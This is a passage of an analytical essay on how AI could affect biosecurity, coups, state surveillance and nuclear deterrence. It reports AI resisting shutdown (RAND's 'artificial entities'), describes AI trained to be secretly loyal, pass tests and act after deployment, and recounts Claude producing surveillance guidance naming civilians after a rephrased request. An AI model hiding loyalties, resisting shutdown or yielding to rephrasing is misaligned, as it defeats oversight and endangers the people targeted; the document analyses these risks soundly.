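| Germicidal light | Hundreds of dollars or more per lamp | Older systems are proven, newer lamps need more safety data | Years |
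| Reusable respirators | Tens of dollars each | Ready | Days, if a stockpile exists |
| Fast vaccines | Billions of dollars | Proven for some types of disease | 11 months in 2020, with 100 days as the international goal |

Screening DNA orders has had the most political attention. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. Many companies do so voluntarily. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, complains that competitors who skip the checks may win the order (*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

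In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA suppliers in calling for mandatory screening, in a letter announced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies' support is welcome but commits them to little, since the suppliers would do most of the screening.

The White House issued a policy on DNA screening on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who takes federal money for life sciences must buy DNA only from certified suppliers, who must screen orders with software the government has tested. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block jobs that a certified screener hasn't approved. Privately funded buyers can still use uncertified suppliers.

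The timing formula shows where the delay lies. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so *D* is about 0.9 years for federally funded buyers, and ordinary screening needs no more research. For the whole American market, suppose that Congress passes a law in March 2027, officials take the year that NTI proposes to write the rules, and suppliers get another 11 months to comply. That makes *D* about 2.3 years. Recognising dangerous sequences that AI has redesigned does need research. If *R* is 2, *s* is 0.6 and *k* is 10, all of them guesses, then

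T = 2 × (0.06 + 0.4) + 2.3 ≈ 3.2 years

Officials can write rules while the research continues, so this estimate is somewhat too long. But even an unlimited *k* would save only about six weeks, whereas a law that took effect a year sooner would save a year.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, a funder. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders, and 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If the 90% applied to those that screen, a randomly chosen supplier would catch a dangerous order about 72% of the time. This would help mainly if suppliers reported the orders they caught, because otherwise the buyer could try another supplier. The new American policy requires such reports.

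American standards for screening nucleic acid synthesis don't apply in China, which has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers that want American customers to adopt the standards. That seems plausible for large exporters, but much less so for small firms that sell only at home.

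The remaining defences matter once a disease is spreading. If infections double every week, a warning two weeks earlier means a quarter as many people are infected when the response begins. At that rate, one case becomes about 20,000 in 100 days, so even a vaccine developed in that time would come late unless something else had slowed the disease.

Cleaner air and respirators could together shrink an outbreak that neither would stop alone. Suppose each patient would otherwise infect three others, air cleaning prevents 40% of infections, and respirators prevent half of the rest. Each patient then infects 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 others, so the outbreak shrinks. Both measures also work before anyone has identified the disease, which is a great advantage if AI makes new diseases possible.

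Respirators look like the best value. At $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, and the stockpile could keep food, water and power running through a severe pandemic. AI can't do much to speed this up, because the delay comes from buying equipment and installing it in buildings.

Testing and producing a vaccine can take far longer than designing it. In 2020 scientists designed one of the first Covid vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Testing and production took up nearly all of the next 11 months, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, aims to speed up vaccine discovery and prevent misuse. Keeping factories ready between pandemics might save more time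 than better vaccine designs.

### Medicine and longer life

Better medicine could improve human welfare more than almost any other candidate technology. A cure for lung cancer alone could save more than a million lives a year. But medical advances would hardly change who builds superintelligence, because other countries could buy or copy them, and a healthier population increases a country's power only slowly.

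Governments see some strategic value in medicine. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed restricting American investment in certain foreign biotechnology, including drugs and vaccines (National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*). A country that depends on a rival for antibiotics is vulnerable in a war, but this is a supply problem that applies to existing drugs as much as to new ones.

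Most new drugs also take too long to develop. Human trials usually last several years, and about nine in ten of the candidates that enter them fail. AI could help a lot by picking better candidates, but each successful drug would still need trials. Treatments that slow ageing would take even longer to test, since the surest proof is that people live longer. If superintelligence were long delayed, such a treatment could make the delay less harmful, as Bostrom's 2026 model implies, but it could also keep a dictator in power for decades longer.

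### Risk that builds up over time

Biological attack is what Bostrom calls a state risk, meaning that the total risk grows for as long as the danger lasts. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.5% this year. If superintelligence arrives at the end of the year and removes the danger, the total risk is 0.5%. If it takes five years to arrive, and wider access to biotechnology doubles the yearly chance each year, the total is about 15%. Defences that held the yearly chance at 0.5% would keep the total to about 2.5% over five years and about 7% over 15.

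This makes biology a fairly low priority in the sudden world, apart from cheap precautions such as stockpiles. It matters much more in the broad-acceleration world, where AI improves for years and spreads to everyone while buildings and regulations change slowly. If reasoning tools come first, governments might see the danger sooner and pay for defences before an attack.

A long delay before superintelligence gives the risk the most time to grow, and mirror life could become feasible. A treaty that stopped new AI models would not remove the ones people had already downloaded. But a decade is enough time to improve the air in most public buildings and extend screening to most countries, and the delay is far safer if governments use it to do so.

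A pandemic could also affect AI development. Covid did not obviously slow it, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in the middle of 2020, but a much deadlier disease might close chip factories and keep data-centre technicians at home. The shortage of workers would give companies a strong reason to automate. The political effects might be larger. If the pandemic was deliberate and investigators found that an AI had helped the attackers, governments could impose in weeks the kind of restrictions they had debated for years, which would make a long delay in AI development more likely. If governments suspected a rival state instead, they would probably trust its promises about AI even less.

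## Surveillance and automated security forces

If a pandemic turned out to be deliberate, governments would probably watch their own citizens more closely. Until recently, watching a whole population took a large staff. In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informants to watch 16 million people.

Rulers need even more people to enforce their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always stop a crackdown. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the army replaced him and cleared the streets.

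This dependence on other people is the loyalty constraint: a ruler can do only what enough people will carry out. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, each with an independent 95% chance of going along. All 20 do so only 36% of the time. If machines cut the number to three, the chance is 86%. (Real commanders watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, so they are likelier than this to move together, in either direction.)

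### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the loyalty constraint almost entirely, so that a few people, or even one, could take over an established democracy. Davidson, who works at Forethought, discusses the argument in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

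The paper identifies three new dangers, which could lead to a coup by several routes. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could train systems that are secretly loyal to them, pass every test and act only after the army has deployed them. A few insiders could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

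| Route | What it requires | Safeguards that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup, using automated forces | Machines able to act without soldiers, and control over them through orders, hidden loyalties or hacking | Several suppliers, audits for hidden loyalties, no single person in command of all the machines |
| New armed force, built outside the army | Exclusive access to very strong AI, and enough factories and secrecy | Government oversight of AI projects, and access to the same models for outsiders |
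| Takeover from elected office | A leader who can replace uncooperative officials with obedient AI | AI that refuses to help with illegal power grabs, and equally good AI for courts and legislators |

A coup would not require a fully automated army, because some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. Davidson and his co-authors want companies and governments to agree on safeguards early, while nobody knows who would gain from a coup.

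An AI designed to refuse illegal orders would face a difficult choice in a disputed election, when each side claims to be the lawful government. It would have to decide which side is right or refuse to help either. Refusing both would at least deny a would-be dictator the AI's labor.

### Why a coup might fail

Automated forces still need people to maintain them, supply electricity and install updates. A few hundred technicians could have the power that thousands of soldiers have now. But they would have to notice a coup, agree to resist it and act, perhaps within hours. A leader can also screen a few hundred people for loyalty much more easily than an army.

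The plotters would also have to trust the AI. In the online discussion *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that people can't easily use AI to seize power while using humans to keep that AI under control. An attempted coup could therefore put the AI in charge. This risk should deter careful plotters, but it makes careless ones more dangerous.

Divided elites are probably the best protection in the near term. Generals, judges, intelligence chiefs and rich company owners all lose influence if one person no longer needs them, so they have good reason to block the automation that would make them dispensable. They may not recognize the threat in time, because each step toward that automation can look like an ordinary way to save money.

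Taking power is easier than keeping it. Myanmar's army seized the government in a morning in February 2021, then faced mass strikes and a civil war that it was still fighting years later. AI that could do most work would weaken strikes, but rulers will still need people to work until robots can run power stations and harvest crops. Until then, finding opponents before they organise may help a ruler more than robot soldiers would.

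### What face recognition did in China

The best measurement of whether surveillance AI suppresses opposition comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which uses data from before chatbots. The paper compares 9,267 incidents of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. Security agencies bought more face-recognition AI in the three months after unrest in their area.

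The places with the most unrest also bought the most AI, which makes it hard to tell whether the purchases worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, since some conditions make unrest more likely. They tested whether those conditions produced less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

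With all the controls included, the estimate is 28%, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 54%. Unlike the weather, the purchases are not random, so some other difference between places could explain part of the result. The incidents include demands and threats as well as protests.

Police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This suggests the loyalty constraint loosened a little, because fewer officers had to face a crowd. The firms that sold the AI also developed about 49% more software within two years, some of it for commercial customers, so repression helped pay for better AI. However, Beraja and colleagues stress that China's stability did not depend mainly on the technology.

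### Language models as analysts

Face recognition can show who attended a protest, and governments now also use language models to read what those people wrote beforehand. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), the operations involved people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran.

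The Malian case is the most striking because it involved so few people. One consultant in Bamako, who Anthropic believes was working with state intelligence, used Claude to do the engineering for a platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards (The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*). A project like that would once have needed a team of programmers, any of whom might have objected or talked to a journalist.

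Operators linked to China had Claude write dossiers and daily reports on religious leaders, Tibetan groups and Falun Gong practitioners, according to HRIC (2026), a group that monitors human rights in China. They also collected floor plans of religious buildings. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) argue from Anthropic's cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* that AI can replace some of the translators, analysts and programmers this work used to require, so a few employees can supervise daily monitoring. The Chinese-language summary *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026) includes their caution that the cases come from one company, some attributions are uncertain, and nothing in the cases proves the spying led to physical attacks.

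Refusals and account bans helped only a little. In one case, Claude declined to write a surveillance report but produced guidance naming ten civilians after the user rephrased the request. In another, Anthropic banned the account but could not switch off the finished system, which ran entirely on the operator's own computers. ChatGPT refused to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead with Chinese models instead (The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents*).

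The same OpenAI report described an operation against dissidents abroad that seemed to involve hundreds of operators, so AI does not yet let a handful of people carry out repression on their own. Predicting who will become a dissident is still at the research stage. The Chinese company Geedge Networks has worked on this since at least 2024, but a shortage of advanced chips seems to have slowed its progress, according to Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk*.

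### The cost of reading every message

A rough calculation shows how little the reading itself now costs. Suppose a country has 50 million people, and each sends 40 messages a day of 25 tokens each (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). A model reads each person's messages once a day, along with 500 tokens of instructions and background, and returns a one-word rating. That comes to 1,500 tokens per person. Assume that a small model charges $0.10 per million tokens and a leading one $5, round figures close to developers' recent list prices. The small model then costs

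50,000,000 × 1,500 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $7,500 a day

At 250 words a minute, a human reader would need about three minutes to read one person's daily messages. If readers work seven hours a day for 220 days a year, the country would need about 590,000 of them. The table is based on an assumed salary of $10,000 a year for each reader.

| Who reads the messages | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Small model | $2.7 million |
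| Small model, with a leading model rereading the most suspicious 1% | $4.1 million |
| Leading model | $137 million |
| 590,000 people | $5.9 billion |

The small model is about 2,000 times cheaper than human readers, so the government can still afford to use it even if the assumptions are wrong by a factor of ten. The figures leave out the cost of storing messages, transcribing calls and, above all, obtaining the text. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, forces a government to hack phones, make companies weaken their apps or push people towards an app whose messages it can read. Encryption therefore protects privacy far more than the cost of reading does.

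Mistakes would also create work. If 5,000 people are organising protests and the model classifies 99% of people correctly, it flags 4,950 organisers and about 500,000 others. A government that wanted evidence would need many investigators to sort through them, but one that didn't care about evidence could automatically deny all of them passports and train tickets without using any police officers.

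### The case for watching everyone

Surveillance could also save lives. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few people would do it, and no ordinary police force could stop them all.

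His hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

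Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question. If a new biotechnology let one person kill hundreds of millions, he argues, general protection would require real-time surveillance of everyone, perhaps in place before the technology was invented. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that transmits encrypted sound and video. Giving everyone a $140 tag would cost less than 1% of world output, according to a press article reposted as *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*. Bostrom's claim is conditional and he also discusses the dangers, as a commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out, though critics often read it as a recommendation.

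A surveillance and security system able to stop one person making a weapon alone in a kitchen could also stop any political opposition. If it removes a 5% chance of catastrophe but adds a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, and the two outcomes are about equally bad, it does more harm than good. It would also do little to stop weapons programmes run by the governments that operate it.

Narrower measures, which would monitor thousands of laboratories instead of billions of people, look much better for now. Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else, and having some laboratories check their staff's backgrounds.

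Some monitoring can detect threats while revealing little else. A sniffer dog at an airport indicates which bags may contain explosives and reveals nothing else about them. Cryptography lets a screener compare a DNA order with a list of dangerous sequences without seeing the order. An AI auditor like the one Forethought proposes for treaties could handle harder cases by reporting only whether private records contain a specific threat. The main weakness is that an official could change the definition of a threat from making a pathogen to planning a march. A safe design would need several independent bodies to approve any change to the definition, and courts able to check what the system had flagged.

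### When it would become permanent

Surveillance can arrive before superintelligence in every scenario, because it works with existing models. Fully automated security forces come later, because they need robots or drones that can keep control of a city.

If the intelligence explosion comes suddenly, soldiers and police will still be human when it begins. The main danger is that someone makes the most advanced AI secretly loyal to them, or keeps exclusive control of it, and uses the resulting superintelligence to build whatever forces they need. Audits at a few AI companies would then matter more than rules for police drones.

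The loyalty constraint is most at risk in the broad-acceleration world, because governments have years to replace staff, and high unemployment causes more unrest and gives them reason to fear it. If reasoning tools come first, the software that checks politicians' promises could also compile files on their critics, but citizens would be better at noticing abuses. A long delay gives existing rulers the most time to entrench themselves through surveillance, and gives robots the most time to mature. Governments enforcing an AI treaty would also have an excuse to monitor more than computer chips.

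A regime would be locked in once its ruler could find opponents before they organised, enforce orders without people who might refuse, and hand the system over intact to a successor. Dictatorships have usually ended because elites split, soldiers defected, the dictator died or a foreign power intervened. AI could directly reduce the first two risks to a regime. It might also make a dictator's death less disruptive, because machines could keep enforcing the dead leader's instructions. Foreign intervention would remain possible unless the regime was also secure against other states.

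One early sign would be governments spending more on monitoring while hiring fewer police, as happened in parts of China. Another would be one office gaining the power to change the instructions of every police system without a second approval, or a government letting drones use force without asking an officer. A leader might also dismiss many experienced commanders without losing control. Procurement records and police payrolls would show some of this years in advance, if governments kept publishing them.

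## Military technology and nuclear deterrence

Surveillance and obedient machines could protect a ruler from his own people, but not from foreign armies. To deter foreign attacks, nuclear-armed states rely on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. As long as two rivals both have it, attacking first is suicidal. Could any technology before superintelligence give one state a decisive strategic advantage even though its rivals can still retaliate?

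A much larger economy probably does not let a state dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival, because a rival that can destroy its cities does not have to accept every demand. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says that contests between nuclear powers depend more on nerve than on strength. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage has produced much leverage on the issues that Russia and North Korea care about most.

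A state can use the threat of nuclear retaliation to protect only what it would risk its own destruction for. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody would have believed a threat to use them. A state with much better AI could therefore win wars over third countries. If the United States lost the race to AGI, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. That would be a large shift in power, but well short of a decisive strategic advantage, which would require taking away rivals' ability to retaliate.

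### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre of RAND set out a broader list of dangers for the US Senate, based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, describes them as follows:

1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly produce a weapon that gives its first owner a decisive lead, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back in kind.
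2. **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what makes a state powerful, and so favour the states best able to adapt.
3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might guide people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
4. **Artificial entities.** An AGI might act on its own in the world, against its makers' intentions, and resist being switched off.
5. **Instability.** The race to build AGI might cause a war, even if AGI itself never gives anybody a decisive lead.

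A government that expects a wonder weapon will try to invent it first, but in a systemic shift, quick adoption matters more than invention, much as Ding argues for economies. Adoption requires training, purchasing and army reorganisation. Mitre thinks military history supports this emphasis on adoption. He offers the list to defence planners as a checklist and gives no probabilities, so they can't use it to decide which problem deserves the most money.

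### Numbers, hiding and command

A later RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), examines systemic shifts in more detail. It covers quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War, defines a force's strength as the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example that applies the law to 300 fighter jets, each nine times as lethal as a drone, against 950 cheap drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. The two sides would be equal at 900 drones, three times the number of jets.

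The ratio of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's first jet fighter had roughly that advantage over the American Mustang. RAND suspects that no side will gain a much larger advantage over a capable enemy. AI matters because it could make fighters cheaper, since a robotic one needs no pilot, life support or training flights. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. The drones would have to outnumber the crewed fighters three to one to win, so at that price they would cost about two-thirds as much as the crewed force.

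The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy. If the jets could fight the drones one at a time, the break-even number would be 2,700 and the jets would be the better buy. Cheap drones also have to reach the battle, which is harder across the Pacific than across a front line.

RAND expects AI to help both the hider and the searcher. An AI could coordinate thousands of decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage, so that the enemy's sensors return far too many possible targets. RAND adds that combining data from many sensors belongs to a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. This helps the hider less than it seems to, because a good approximate answer may be enough to aim a missile. RAND argues more convincingly that even a superintelligence can't analyse information it doesn't have.

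Command stays partly centralized and partly local for a similar reason. Frontline units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, however good their software is. Large headquarters are also easy targets. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes an American general who calls Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts". The experts Breaking Defense consulted think AI works best when it helps junior commanders act on their own, which might favour democracies if dictators distrust their officers. RAND likewise expects armies to keep setting goals at the top and leaving the methods to local units.

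### Drones in recent wars

Azerbaijan used drones to destroy many of Armenia's tanks and air defences in 2020, and won in 44 days. In Ukraine both sides had drones, which made it very dangerous to move vehicles near the front. But neither army won a decisive victory in more than three years of intensive drone warfare, partly because each copied the other's improvements within months.

Few of these drones were autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Scharre visited Ukraine and reported in a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, that people still piloted most of the drones remotely. Jamming the link to the pilot can therefore defeat the drone. Both armies have responded by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables, and by using software that steers the drone over the last stretch after a pilot has picked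 the target.

Full autonomy would remove the link and let one person launch hundreds of drones. But nobody could call off an attack on the wrong target, and two automated forces facing each other might start shooting before any commander decided to. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* describes Russia and Ukraine racing to speed up targeting with AI, and assumes that such technology will bring a decisive strategic advantage. The stalemate in Ukraine is evidence against this, at least between rivals with similar equipment.

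Drones have already damaged a nuclear arsenal. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones, launched from trucks hidden deep inside Russia, to attack airfields that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But parked bombers are the easiest part of an arsenal to find, and the attack did not touch Russia's submarines, silos or mobile launchers.

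### The case for a disarming strike

A successful disarming strike would have to destroy the rest as well. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker must do at the same time:

1. Stop the enemy from launching its missiles on warning, before the first warhead lands.
2. Find every missile submarine and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Find and destroy every mobile launcher.
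4. Hit every hardened silo almost directly.
5. Shoot down whatever survives.
6. Overcome the reluctance of its own leaders to use nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks effective missile defenses have been out of reach because of cost, not physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. But much of the cost of military hardware comes from design, testing, paperwork and management, which AI could do. He expects costs to fall tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, but only for the country that leads in AI.

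The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would search for mobile launchers and the faint wakes of submarines, and laser satellites would scan up to 200 metres below the sea's surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow the submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors would wait in orbit. Missiles accurate to within a few metres could carry small warheads. Pimpale thinks this would reduce the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands, and so make leaders less reluctant to order one. Missiles fired on a low path from nearby submarines could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving the other side little time to launch on warning.

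His numbers don't quite support the conclusion. He says it becomes rational to build more interceptors when they cost $100,000 each, which is a hundredfold cut from $10 million. He forecasts only a tenfold cut, which would bring the price of an interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile.

The tenfold cut is itself doubtful. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48% of spending and administration 21 to 22%. Even if AI did all of that work for free, the other 31 to 51% of spending would remain, so costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require AI to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the cost of building and launching. Some of this may be possible, because the price of bought-in parts includes design costs. For example, a device that satellites use to orient themselves can cost over $100,000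 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But design costs per unit are largest when a company makes only a few units. The projects that matter most would spread these costs over tens of thousands of interceptors, so AI would save the least on them.

The attacker's lead would also have to last for years. If its rival's AI is less than a year behind, the rival gets the same savings long before the satellites and interceptors are finished. Pimpale's argument therefore holds only if the access gap becomes much wider than it is now, or if a few months of AI progress come to equal decades of ordinary engineering.

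### Finding the weapons and stopping them

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think deterrence will probably survive. They examine the same parts of the arsenal but give more weight to physics and countermeasures.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks nearly all radio and radar. They are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. The defender could respond by jamming or by playing recordings of a submarine through loudspeakers. Both sides of the dispute agree that satellites alone can't follow a submarine continuously, so tracking would depend heavily on underwater drones. Pimpale expects AI to make these drones far better, but Winter-Levy notes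 that most can't stay at sea for long or communicate far without giving themselves away. He cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least 20 years.

Submarine tracking has weakened a nuclear deterrent before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, and for a time part of its deterrent was weaker than it looked.

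Mobile launchers are more exposed. Intelligence agencies collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can read, and AI is good at sorting them. An attacker that can narrow down a launcher's position needs fewer warheads to hit it. Traditional tricks such as moving at night or under cloud don't work against radar satellites. Cheap countermeasures might still work, including netting over roads, dummy trucks, tunnels and faster driving, and none of them requires advanced AI. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down some of the satellites.

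Missile defence has to track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour of launch. AI could improve the tracking and perhaps the interceptors, but it would need data that rivals have good reason to hide or falsify in order to tell warheads from decoys. Decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo like Russia's Poseidon, or a bomb smuggled into a port.

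Command systems may be the weakest part of a nuclear deterrent, because an attacker who blocks the launch order doesn't have to find the weapons. The American command system has more than 150 components, and AI is most likely to threaten it through cyberattacks. But some parts of command systems barely depend on computing. A bunker 700 metres underground can survive a direct nuclear hit even if everyone knows where it is. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain seems to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, because a rehearsal would look like the start of a war. Winter-Levy therefore thinks a cyberattack is more useful for delaying retaliation than for preventing it.

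If AI improves gradually, he and Lalwani have the better case, because an attacker has to solve all of these problems on the same day without a full test, while a defender needs only one of its systems to work. Pimpale would reply that each new silo or launcher might cost a lagging country more to build than it costs the leader to destroy, but that depends on the price cuts, which he has not shown to be likely.

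### Interceptors in orbit

A single country could have an enormous lead in launch costs. A November 2026 Forethought podcast episode discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its very large Starship rocket is flying. The United States might then try to keep rivals out of space. But its share of launch capacity would not by itself give it control of space, because rivals could still launch as much as they do today, and it takes far less to wreck a satellite network than to build one.

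The main military use would be Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump announced in May 2025. He said it would cost $175 billion and promised to have it working before his term ends in January 2029. As of November 2026, its space-based interceptors were still only planned. Winter-Levy mentions a cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years, 20 times Trump's figure, for a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

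Much of the expense comes from the interceptors' orbits. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most interceptors are too far away to reach a missile when it takes off. If one in 500 is within reach, and a rival adds ten missiles at one site and fires them together, the shield needs about 5,000 more interceptors to get a single shot at each. Even at $100,000 apiece, these interceptors cost $500 million, compared with $10 million for the missiles. Interceptors that wait until the missiles are coasting through space have more time, but they have to deal with decoys.

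A missile defence system that would fail against a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival had left after a disarming strike, so rivals find missile defence threatening even when its owner calls it purely defensive. Their possible responses, according to Forethought, include jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and attacks on launch sites. They could also explode a nuclear weapon in orbit. An American nuclear test in space accidentally damaged several satellites in 1962. Avi Parrack, one of the podcast's guests, expects the United States to build the means to break deterrence from space but hold back from using it, though a rival could hardly count on that restraint.

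### How many of 200 warheads survive

Suppose that a country has 200 warheads, and that an attacker finds and destroys each one with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

Even in the last row, the attacker has about an 18% chance of losing at least one city. To be 99% sure of destroying every warhead, it would need a 99.995% success rate against each one.

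Whether two surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack is a political question. Most academic theorists think they are, because no gain is worth losing even a few cities. A second school, which has long shaped American policy, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that the ability to limit damage is therefore worth having. A leader who shares this second view might see the middle row as an opportunity, at least in a desperate crisis.

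Real warheads don't fail independently, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200. If the whole arsenal were on one submarine that the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking, an average of two warheads would still survive, but the attacker would have a 99% chance of destroying every warhead and a 1% chance of facing all 200. Putting many warheads in one place therefore makes an attack a more tempting gamble. A successful cyberattack on launch orders would have a similar effect, because it could disable weapons of every type at once.

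The attacker's mistakes are correlated too. Suppose software seems to give an attacker a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, but there is a 5% chance that decoys have fooled it and the true figure is 50%. The average number of survivors then rises from 0.2 to about 5, and there is a one in 20 chance that around 100 warheads survive and can be used to retaliate. Testing can't rule this out, because the only full test is the attack itself. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI's claim to know where all of China's weapons are. The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s also suggests that leaders may not use an advantage they have.

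### Fear of a breakthrough

A state that expects to lose its deterrent might act before it is sure. It could put its missiles on higher alert, let junior officers launch them, or build what Goldstein and Salib call a "dead hand", which fires automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the launch. These steps make retaliation more certain and an accidental war more likely. A state could also attack its rival's satellites or chip factories while it still could.

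All of this could happen without a real breakthrough. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND crisis exercises in which participants' beliefs about the advantage of being first influenced how seriously they considered steps that could destabilise relations with China. Officials facing a real decision will have poorer information than they would like and a motive to assume the worst.

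Proposals for avoiding such a war differ on whether to rely on threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other over AI, and prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, mainly emphasize resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. Their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. It draws on the Cold War, when each superpower became less afraid of a surprise attack once its own forces could survive one.

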